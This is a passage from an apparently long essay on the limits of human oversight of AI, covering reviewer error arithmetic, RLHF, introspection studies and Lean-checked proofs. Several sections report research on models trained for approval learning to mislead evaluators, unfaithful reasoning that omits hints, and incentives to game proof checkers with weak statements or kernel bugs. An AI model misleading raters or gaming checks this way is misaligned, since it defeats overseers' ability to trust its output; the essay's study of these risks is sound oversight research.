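Results from medicine look more encouraging. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviews 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025, mostly about diagnosis, and finds that most of them reported benefits from combining people and AI. However, the studies usually measured short-term performance on a task rather than what happened to patients.

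An average benefit can also hide what happens when the AI is wrong. Green cites a 2020 study by Kiani and colleagues in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse. Suppose a doctor alone diagnoses 80% of patients correctly, and an AI tool diagnoses 90% correctly. With the tool, the doctor is right 95% of the time when its advice is right and 40% of the time when its advice is wrong. Among 1,000 patients, the doctor correctly diagnoses 855 of the 900 the tool gets right and 40 of the 100 it gets wrong. The total is 895, compared with 800 without the tool.

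A study would report this as a large benefit, even though the doctor misses most of the tool's mistakes and the tool alone would have been right for 900 patients. To find out whether doctors are useful overseers, researchers have to report separately the cases where the tool gave wrong advice.

### Whether feedback helps

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that these experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. They re-examined all 74 papers in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical study was one session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback about the right answers. Only ten papers included such feedback.

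Berger and colleagues again compared each combination with the better of the person and the AI alone. The average *g* was −0.31 where people received explanations from the AI but no feedback, and +0.30 where they received both. The 95% interval for the second figure ran from −0.18 to +0.48, so the true value might be zero or negative. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so other differences between the studies may explain the result.

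Feedback would plausibly help, because explanations cannot show people how often a system is right. But some of the decisions that concern lawmakers provide poor feedback. An employer never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, and a judge never learns whether a detained defendant would have committed a crime if released.

### The arithmetic of a fallible checker

A checker reduces errors only if they fix more mistakes than they add. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong, an error rate of 5%. Ruth, the reviewer in the earlier examples, fixes 40% of the errors but also overturns 3% of the 950 right answers. On average, she fixes 20 errors and adds 28.5, which brings the total to 58.5 and raises the error rate to 5.85%.

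The general condition is simple. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors that Ruth corrects, and *w* the share of right answers that she wrongly overturns. The error rate after her review is:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

This is lower than *e* only if the errors she adds, (1 − *e*)*w*, are fewer than those she removes, *ec*. So she improves accuracy only if:

*w* < *ec* / (1 − *e*)

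With *e* at 5% and *c* at 40%, the limit is 0.02 / 0.95, or about 2.1%. To stay under it, Ruth must make more corrections than wrongful overrides, but corrections are only 20 of her 48.5 changes, or about 41%.

The limit becomes stricter as systems improve. The table assumes that Ruth still fixes 40% of errors and wrongly overturns 3% of right answers:

| System's error rate alone | Error rate after Ruth's review | Highest rate of wrongful overrides at which she does no harm |
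|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.4% | 10% |
| 5% | 5.85% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 3.57% | 0.4% |

A reviewer who was useful for an early version of a system can therefore make a later version worse without becoming any less skilled.

The calculation also shows a problem with judging reviewers by how often they disagree with the system. Green notes that some official guidance treats decisions as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. But a perfect reviewer of a system with a 5% error rate would agree with it 95% of the time. If Ruth has to disagree more often to prove she is paying attention, she may overturn more correct answers.

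Ruth could do much better by reviewing fewer cases. Suppose the system flags the 100 decisions in which it has the lowest confidence, and these contain 30 of its 50 errors. If Ruth reviews only those, at the same rates as before, she fixes 12 errors and adds about 2, which leaves about 40 errors, or 4%. This depends on low confidence being a good predictor of error, and Ruth will never see the other 20 errors because the system had higher confidence in those decisions.

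Counting errors also treats them all as equally harmful, but Article 14 aims to reduce risk. In the original example, Ruth's review is worthwhile if each error she fixes would have done at least about 1.4 times as much harm as each wrongful override. If the system's errors are missed bleeds and her wrongful overrides only lead to unnecessary second scans, she may save lives while raising the error rate. If her wrongful overrides instead keep people in jail, she may do more harm than good while lowering the error rate.

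### Training, authority and better interfaces

One reply to Green is that overseers fail because organisations do not prepare or support them properly. Training can reduce some aspects of automation bias but does not eliminate it. It is worthwhile if it raises the share of errors that overseers fix without making them overturn many more correct answers.

Authority to override is necessary too, but judges already have it and often use it badly, according to Green. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on an account by Sterz and colleagues with four requirements for an effective overseer. Formal authority meets only the first, the power to intervene. The person must also know enough to recognise a risk, be in control of their own actions (not exhausted or drunk, for example), and want to do the job properly.

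Faas and colleagues held workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about focusing on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. They then designed interfaces on paper, asking for a clearer role, more insight into how the AI reached its grades, and contact with other overseers. Because the designs were only on paper, they cannot show whether overseers would catch more errors.

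Green mentions a simpler change with some experimental support, asking people for their own decision before showing them the algorithm's. This gives them something to compare with the output, but it also uses up much of the time that automation was meant to save.

No single remedy is likely to be enough, because effective oversight depends on several conditions. In the framework by Gaube and colleagues, which came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, overseers need to have the right information, notice the warning signs in it and interpret them correctly. They must then be able to act, and an action must exist that would work in the time available. For example, a radiologist with a stop button also needs some sign that a scan is wrong, and even a clear warning is of no use without time to look again.

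Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into layers. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects individual reports, developers look for declining performance across many cases, and a compliance officer can demand that they retrain the system. This matters for shared limits because the layers require different abilities. Someone who audits 10,000 past loans can discover that a model's error rate has doubled, even if they can't predict whether a particular borrower will repay. But the audit requires records of how those loans turned out, and it comes too late to help the people who applied for them.

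Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that even a well-designed arrangement can deteriorate. People are bad at watching passively for long periods, and productivity targets may reward them for approving outputs quickly. Relying on AI can also erode the expertise they need to oversee it. The paper cites a 2025 study of this risk among doctors who perform colonoscopies. Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that it helped clarify responsibilities and expose gaps, but they did not measure whether it reduced harm.

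### Reasons other than accuracy

A society may want people to oversee AI even if their oversight does not make decisions more accurate. One reason is *accountability*, meaning that somebody must explain a decision and answer for it. A judge who predicts crime no better than a program can still give reasons for a sentence, which a higher court can review. This accountability depends on the judge's duties and powers rather than on better judgement, so the limits that judges share with AI do not affect it.

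Holding overseers accountable is fair only if they have some control. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations may make overseers scapegoats for failures they could not have prevented. For example, an official who has 15 seconds per case should not be held accountable for a system that someone else chose.

Another reason is *contestability*, people's ability to challenge decisions about them. Twelve of the policies in Green's survey let people ask for a human to reconsider an automated decision. Suppose an agency refuses someone a benefit because its database shows the wrong income. The applicant brings a payslip, and an official reverses the decision. The official only needs to be willing to look at the new evidence and able to act on it, even if the algorithm is better at assessing claims. Green points out that this right helps only those who know about it and have the means to use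 it, and that the decision may already have harmed them by the time they do.

Human oversight also concerns *legitimacy*, or who has the right to decide. Whether to detain a defendant depends partly on how much risk the public should accept to protect a person's freedom, and no prediction can settle that. Many people want someone with a public mandate to make that choice. However, adding an overseer does not make every use of AI legitimate. Green notes that critics of police facial recognition object to the surveillance itself, which would continue even if the system and its overseers never made a mistake.

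Researchers can study whether oversight achieves these aims, but the healthcare review found that they often discuss accountability and rarely test it. Lawmakers should also know that these benefits can come with more errors. In the original example, requiring Ruth to review every decision adds 8.5 errors per 1,000 decisions. Lawmakers might keep most of the benefits with fewer added errors by having her hear appeals instead, where the people affected can give her information that the system never had.

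## What people can report about their own preferences and reasons

An appeal can correct a decision because the applicant knows something the agency does not. People likewise seem to know things about what they want that no AI system knows. If people have privileged access to anything, it is most likely to their own wants.

### Approval as the standard

Developers rely on this advantage when they train models on people's choices between answers, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). RLHF does not check the choices against anything else, so an answer counts as good if people approve of it.

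For some requests, the person's approval is the right standard. If Ruth, the reviewer in the earlier examples, asks for a birthday poem and likes the first of two drafts better, no expert can tell her that she really likes the second. But suppose she asks for a program that sorts invoices by date. She is the authority on whether she wants them in order of date or amount, but she can be wrong about whether the program sorts them correctly. It might mishandle 29 February without her noticing. RLHF treats her ratings of the poem and the program alike, even though the first settles which poem she likes and the second is only evidence that the program works.

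UK AISI's research agenda assumes that a model's outputs have a quality that is knowable in theory, even if raters cannot see it. Raters' judgments differ most from that quality when the outputs are hardest to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that human approval does not indicate correctness on research tasks that are hard to supervise.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

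The best-known experiment on this gap is now mainly of historical interest. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on two tasks and asked people to judge the answers before and after training. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators had access to the story and three minutes to judge the answer. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it.

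Human ratings were too expensive to use throughout training, so the researchers used substitutes. For the stories, a second model predicted human judgements. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators mostly wrote simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
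|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three versions. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained models' programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. They also wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed others.

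Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward model never saw the story. The model in training saw only the beginning, which in about 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, but their paper does not mention it.

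Chandna and colleagues reran one version of the story task with the full stories, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. When they kept the newer model but removed the text that had been missing in the original run, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two versions.

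The original evaluators did approve more wrong answers, so the experiment still shows that training can produce answers that mislead people. It is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF does this, because a competent developer would let the model read the story. Chandna and colleagues accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead. Kenton and colleagues have since observed approval rising while accuracy fell, but their judge was an AI model.

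### Reasons that people give but did not act on

Psychologists have doubted people's explanations of their own choices since Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. Developers who ask raters to explain their choices might therefore learn less than they hope.

In one study, 52 shoppers said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

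People also credit influences that had no effect. In another study, 152 students read a passage from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, yet 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted that it would have much the same effect.

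That last result suggests that people don't explain their reactions by observing what caused them, because if they did, their explanations should be more accurate than an outsider's guesses. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people instead apply general theories about what usually causes such reactions. Their reports are therefore right when the real cause is obvious but wrong when it is unexpected, such as the position of a pair of stockings.

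Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They also conceded that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that people might report more accurately if interrupted in the middle of a judgement.

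Critics objected that the paper never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report. They also found unsuitable statistical tests in several of the supporting studies, and their reanalysis of one follow-up study showed that participants had some access to their reasons. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended reports that people give while still working on a problem, as opposed to explanations they construct afterwards. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats this dispute as typical of how polarised views of introspection had become. The strong claim that people have no access to their reasons is therefore doubtful, but the weaker claim that a fluent and sincere explanation may be wrong has held up better.

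### Choices that people did not make

The shoppers' explanations were wrong on average, but nobody could show that a particular shopper was mistaken. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to show when a particular person's explanation was wrong. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in three of the fifteen pairs secretly handed over the other one.

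People noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting everyone who later claimed to have noticed raised the figure to no more than 26%. Swaps between very different faces were no easier to detect than swaps between similar ones. People noticed somewhat more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but they still missed most of them.

People showed as much confidence, detail and emotion when explaining choices they had not made as when explaining choices they had. Some mentioned features that only the swapped face had, so those features cannot have been the reason for the original choice. Others mentioned features of the face they had actually chosen, such as a smile, that were missing from the photograph in their hand. Johansson and colleagues used the term *choice blindness* for the failure to notice the swap.

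In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) presented the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's research. In a later experiment with jam and tea, people detected no more than a third of the swaps. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that many participants miss such changes even when researchers take account of attention, engagement and social pressure.

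These experiments do not show that the original choices were wrong. Someone may have had a real but slight preference for one face and forgotten it a few seconds later, and Johansson and colleagues drew no conclusion about the cause. People would notice if their employer swapped their job for another, but raters who compare chatbot answers make many quick choices with little at stake, which is much more like choosing between photographs of strangers. It may still be possible to learn from these raters' choices when their explanations are uninformative.

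### Reasons that models give

Language models also explain their answers, and researchers can test these explanations in similar ways. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

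The faulty story experiment produced a model that behaved much like the stocking shoppers. When Chandna and colleagues reproduced the original training, their models each gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions. Position determined their answers, but their arguments were about the story. The comparison is not exact, because the training rewarded persuasive arguments and the model was never asked how it had chosen.

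Also in 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the sum, and another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Like Nisbett and Wilson's participants, it gave a plausible general account instead of describing the process it had used.

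Models can sometimes report an internal state correctly. Lindsey inserted the activity pattern for a particular concept into Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The most successful model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It could not have inferred the concept from the text of the conversation, so the result is evidence that it has some access to its internal states, though far too little for an overseer to rely on.

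### Knowing when an answer is wrong

A person's stated confidence in an answer is a simpler kind of self-report and would be more useful for oversight. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on 3,957 questions from tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. Three people answered each question without help, and the most common answer counted as the group's. The groups were right 62.5% of the time and a Claude Sonnet model 65.3%.

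The people's mistakes overlapped only partly with the model's. Both were wrong on 22% of the questions, compared with 13% if their errors had been unrelated. The people were right and the model wrong on 12.7%, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78% of the time. The mistakes of two models from different companies were more alike than those of a model and a group of people. This is direct evidence that people can add something to a panel of models.

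It is hard to know whether to believe the human or the model. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, its stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The figure was 68% for a Gemini model and 64% for people. But the human figure was based on agreement among the three raters rather than their stated confidence, so it does not show that models' confidence tracks accuracy better than people's does. Shi and colleagues tried many ways of using confidence to choose between the human and the model. Even the best rule for each combination did on average 0.3 percentage points worse than using whichever was better alone.

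Showing people the model's reasons did not solve this. In one version, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. On questions Sonnet got wrong by itself, these groups' accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% for groups without help. Raters were not randomly assigned to the two versions, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

### One limit or two

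People and models can both give a sincere-sounding explanation that does not match what produced the answer. They may share this limit because models learn to explain themselves from text in which people explain themselves, and so could pick up the same theories about what usually causes a choice. Lindsey and colleagues similarly suggested that the model in the addition example learned to explain arithmetic from human explanations but had to develop its own way of doing it.

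That would account for the content of the explanations, but it does not show that people and models fail for the same reason. Nobody has identified the mechanism in people, and a computer need not share a limit of the human brain. The evidence fits two separate limits that produce similar failures better than it fits a single shared limit.

Researchers can test a model in ways they cannot test a person. They can give it the same question a thousand times, move the right answer from A to B, remove a hint, and compare the results, with no memory carried over between trials. A shopper who saw the stockings twice would remember the first time, so Nisbett and Wilson had to compare groups.

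Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, but this is not yet a dependable substitute for honest explanations. Wen and colleagues tested a *probe*, a small program that reads this activity to detect bad outputs. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on the models trained for approval, possibly because a model can be wrong without representing its answer as wrong, which would leave the probe nothing to detect. Shi and colleagues used probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct, but the probes did not consistently improve how well the human and model performed together.

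An overseer who wants to know why a model gave an answer should therefore experiment on the model as well as ask it. Being human gives the overseer no special insight into the model's reasons and only a little into their own.

### Alignment as a human problem

Human judgement enters AI development at many points, so its weaknesses do too. In May 2026, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, argued that making AI systems behave as people prefer is largely a problem about people. Human judgements shape the choice of training data, the ratings, the audits and the supervision of finished systems, yet researchers have hardly studied how people make them. Voudouris and colleagues call for research on five bottlenecks:

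- biased judgement that depends on context
- values that differ between people and that people dispute
- limited attention and time
- difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise
- too little expertise to verify an answer.

Only the second is mainly about what people want. The last three concern whether people can recognise an answer that gives them what they want, and the first affects both. Better tests and tools may help people recognise such an answer, but developers cannot use a test to decide which values to aim for.

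*The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, describes people's values as hidden, dependent on context and changing over time. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) adds that a person may hold several values and not think of all of them when making a judgement, especially when nobody will hold that person accountable. Suppose Ruth is shown two answers about a medical result and clicks on the gentle one instead of the blunter, more complete one. Her click doesn't show whether she values kindness above completeness or didn't think about completeness.

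*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that developers audit approval against independent measures of how well people are overseeing the system. This is sensible where such measures exist. Developers can plant known errors in programs and count how many the raters catch, but they can't test a rater's preference for one poem over another this way, because there is no known error to plant.

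Voudouris and colleagues make a strong case for studying raters, and the results of Shi and colleagues support it, since the people caught errors the models missed. The case is weaker as a claim about where most of the difficulty lies. Understanding Ruth's biases perfectly would help developers discount her mistakes, but it would not help them find out whether a program works if neither she nor anyone else can tell.

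### Who has the final say

Even if people report their values badly, developers cannot infer those values from behaviour alone, as *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) explains. Behaviour depends on both what someone wants and how well they pursue it, so many combinations of the two produce the same behaviour. If Ruth always takes the stairs, she may like stairs, or she may prefer the lift and be bad at getting what she prefers. Choosing the simplest explanation does not settle which is true, because a reasonable account of her values contains information that her behaviour does not. Asking her supplies some of that information, but her answer may change with trivial details such as the order of the questions.

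One response is that people keep the final say over their values no matter how inaccurately they report them. A patient may refuse an operation without being able to explain why, and a vote counts even if the voter is wrong about what swayed them. This authority is a right to decide, like the legitimacy discussed in connection with the law. It does not depend on accurate introspection, so experiments on stockings and photographs cannot refute it.

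Suppose a model could predict with 90% accuracy what Ruth would choose after a week's thought, while her own quick rating matched that choice only 70% of the time. The model's prediction would be better evidence of her considered preference than her quick rating. But Ruth's choice would still be the standard, and researchers could confirm the 90% figure only by letting her think for a week about some of the questions. She could also reject the prediction when she saw it. This arrangement respects her authority better than treating every quick rating as final.

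Ruth might still choose differently after a month, or after talking to a persuasive model, and no experiment can determine which choice is most truly hers. Developers can at least make decisions easy to reverse and let people see the results before committing, since people often find out what they want by living with what they chose.

Ruth is also an authority only on her own preferences. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that the useful questions are whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve this. If Ruth's employer wants the invoice program to pay small suppliers late, even a perfect report of the employer's preferences does not settle whether the program should do it.

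## Machine-checked proofs that few people can follow

A program can check every step of a finished mathematical proof, but no proof can settle whether Ruth's employer should pay small suppliers late. In autumn 2026, AI systems were producing machine-checkable proofs far faster than mathematicians could read them. These proofs are the clearest example so far of people accepting AI work that they do not understand.

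### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. An unreleased AI model had produced the results. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on.

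About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The three withdrawn manuscripts had none, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. Lean would have rejected a step with the wrong sign if anyone had coded that step. But the withdrawals show little about how many errors remain in the other 400 or so manuscripts without code, because people find errors only in what they read. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon, quoted an assessment that most, and perhaps all, of the papers were hard even for experts to read.

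The Lean code that comes with a paper does not always check the paper's main theorem. Of the 290 theorems that came with code, Buzzard counts about 38 for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture itself, but a reader who knew only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

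### How a proof checker works

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Every step must be an axiom, an earlier result, or a statement that follows from previous steps by a fixed rule. For example, a rule of logic gives "n² is even" from "n is even" and "if n is even, then n² is even". A program can confirm this by comparing symbols, so the check doesn't depend on what "even" means or why the author wanted the step.

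In Lean, a small program called the *kernel* checks every step of a proof and rejects the proof if any step fails. The steps can therefore come from any source, even a language model that is usually wrong. Readers no longer have to trust the author, but they do have to trust the kernel, the computer it runs on, the axioms, and the match between the formal statement and the claim they care about.

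People used to write formal proofs by hand, which was very slow. Hales reports that the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and ran to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

A proof checker avoids several of the limits described earlier. Gödel's theorem still applies to Lean, but it does not prevent Lean from checking a proof that somebody has found. The kernel does not tire, and it checks every step, so a flawed argument cannot pass by being obfuscated.

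Checking a proof can take a lot of computing power. When Buzzard tried to check Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine quickly ran out of memory. He succeeded only after Anthropic gave him temporary access to a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a formal version that looks right at first glance: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so this version is false, and it is easy to prove the opposite:

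1. Let a, b and c all be 0, and let n be 3.
2. Then aⁿ + bⁿ = 0 + 0 = 0, and cⁿ = 0.
3. So there are natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, for which aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ.

Lean would correctly accept this proof, but someone who read only the statement's name, "FermatsLastTheorem", would conclude that the proof refuted Fermat's Last Theorem.

Nobody would believe that for long, because everyone knows the theorem is true. The same problem in a less famous statement could cause more trouble. Many mathematicians start the natural numbers at 1. A reviewer with that habit might overlook the problem for the same reason the author did, and adding a second reviewer with the same habit would not help.

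A statement can also be too weak. Suppose Ruth wants a proof that her program sorts invoices by date, and a model writes the formal statement "no invoice in the output has an earlier date than the one before it". A program that deletes every invoice satisfies this, and the proof takes one line. The statement must also require the output to contain exactly the same invoices as the input. Weak statements are easier to prove, so training that rewarded a model for every accepted proof would also reward it for writing weak statements that reviewers miss.

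Reviewing the definitions behind a machine-checked proof can be a lot of work. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The file that states the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. A determined expert could read that much, but when Buzzard wrote his post he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

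Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. This is quite reasonable, though it sounds circular. Mathematicians already accept the classification, and a wrong definition would probably have made the formal version false, like the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows 0. A false statement can't be proved unless Lean or its axioms are faulty. But this reasoning doesn't rule out a statement that is too weak, like the one about the invoices.

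### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the AI model Claude. The hypothesis is that every input where the zeta function equals zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of one half. The zeta function is closely connected to the pattern of the prime numbers.

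The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean and has no readable paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading one at five minutes a page, eight hours a day, would take about seven years with no days off.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how the proof was verified in about a day. Mathlib, the main shared library of Lean mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly Mathlib's statement, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

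Nobody had to follow the argument for any of this. Human judgement was essential only for the wording and definitions of the statement, which people had settled before the proof existed. The hypothesis suits this division of labour unusually well because its statement is short and its proof is enormous.

On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general version of the hypothesis, written without AI. Torres recounts that the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to identify problems in it. This is a single case, and Masullo may be able to repair the draft, but it is hard to use the case as evidence that careful human reading is the safer way to check a very long proof.

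People still lack an explanation of the proof. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) listed three new AI-assisted results in order of how "digested" they were, and put Alpöge's last. The Lean and Mathlib communities left the explanation of the proof's new ideas to future work.

A readable paper does not always explain the machine-checked proof, because its argument may differ from the one Lean checked. Torres summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which shows that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but it does not show that every step in the written version is correct.

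### When the checker has a bug

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it, but only because of a bug in its kernel. Nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it too. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, adds that he knows of no case where an independent checker has caught such an error after a kernel missed it.

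Lean's creator, de Moura, takes a more favourable view of second checkers in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). He explains that the two programs had unrelated bugs and that the false proof had to exploit both. Nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, so only an outdated copy accepted the proof. Lean's developers had a fix for the kernel an hour after they received the bug report.

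Independent checkers therefore help a great deal against accidents, but less against someone who searches for a proof that exploits bugs in both checkers. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being explicitly asked.

Lean's developers have responded by adding checkers that come with proofs of their own. Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision, and also proved it consistent. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) acknowledges the limits of this proof. It assumes that a version of set theory is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem makes some such assumption unavoidable. The official Lean kernel checked the proof, so the proof depends partly on the program that con-leche is meant to back up. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could also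 have bugs, so Breitner produced a version in another programming language.

The chain of supervisors ends in a few fairly small programs that many people have tried to break and have repaired, plus an assumption about set theory that most mathematicians already make, so it does not provide certainty.

### The dispute over the four-colour theorem

Philosophers have argued about proofs like these since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases and used more than 1,000 hours of computer time to check them, work that no person could do by hand.

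In a 1979 paper, *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, Thomas Tymoczko argued that proofs had until then been *surveyable*, meaning a mathematician could go through the whole argument and confirm it. Nobody had done this for the computer's part of the four-color proof. Anyone who accepts the theorem must therefore rely on evidence that the computer worked properly, much as a physicist relies on an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that mathematics now contained knowledge based partly on experiment.

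Tymoczko compared this with an imaginary community of Martians who trust a brilliant mathematician called Simon so completely that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. In Tymoczko's view, appealing to a computer is also an appeal to authority, but a better one than "Simon says" because we have evidence that computers are reliable.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people check one. If mathematicians cannot survey a proof, they may find it harder to know that it is correct, but it is still a proof in the old sense. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued in the same year that relying on experience was nothing new. Traditional proofs often include calculations, and anyone who accepts a calculation is trusting whoever carried it out.

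The history of the four-colour theorem supports these replies. Anyone in the field could have followed every step of Kempe's flawed proof, yet it was accepted for eleven years. Modern mathematicians also take many results on trust. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" that arises because no researcher can personally verify every result.

Tymoczko was right that accepting such a proof depends on evidence about a machine, but this matters less for oversight than it may for philosophy. An overseer who wants to know whether a theorem is true can look at the proof checker's track record, which compares well with that of human referees. The four-colour theorem now has a formal proof, so accepting it no longer depends on trusting programs written only for that problem.

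Surveyability matters more to someone who wants to know why a theorem is true, or what to try next. But even before AI wrote the proofs, people could check a proof without fully understanding it. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal proof of one of his own theorems because he had small lingering doubts about it. According to de Moura, a team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified the proof "without fully understanding" it.

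### A video from every author

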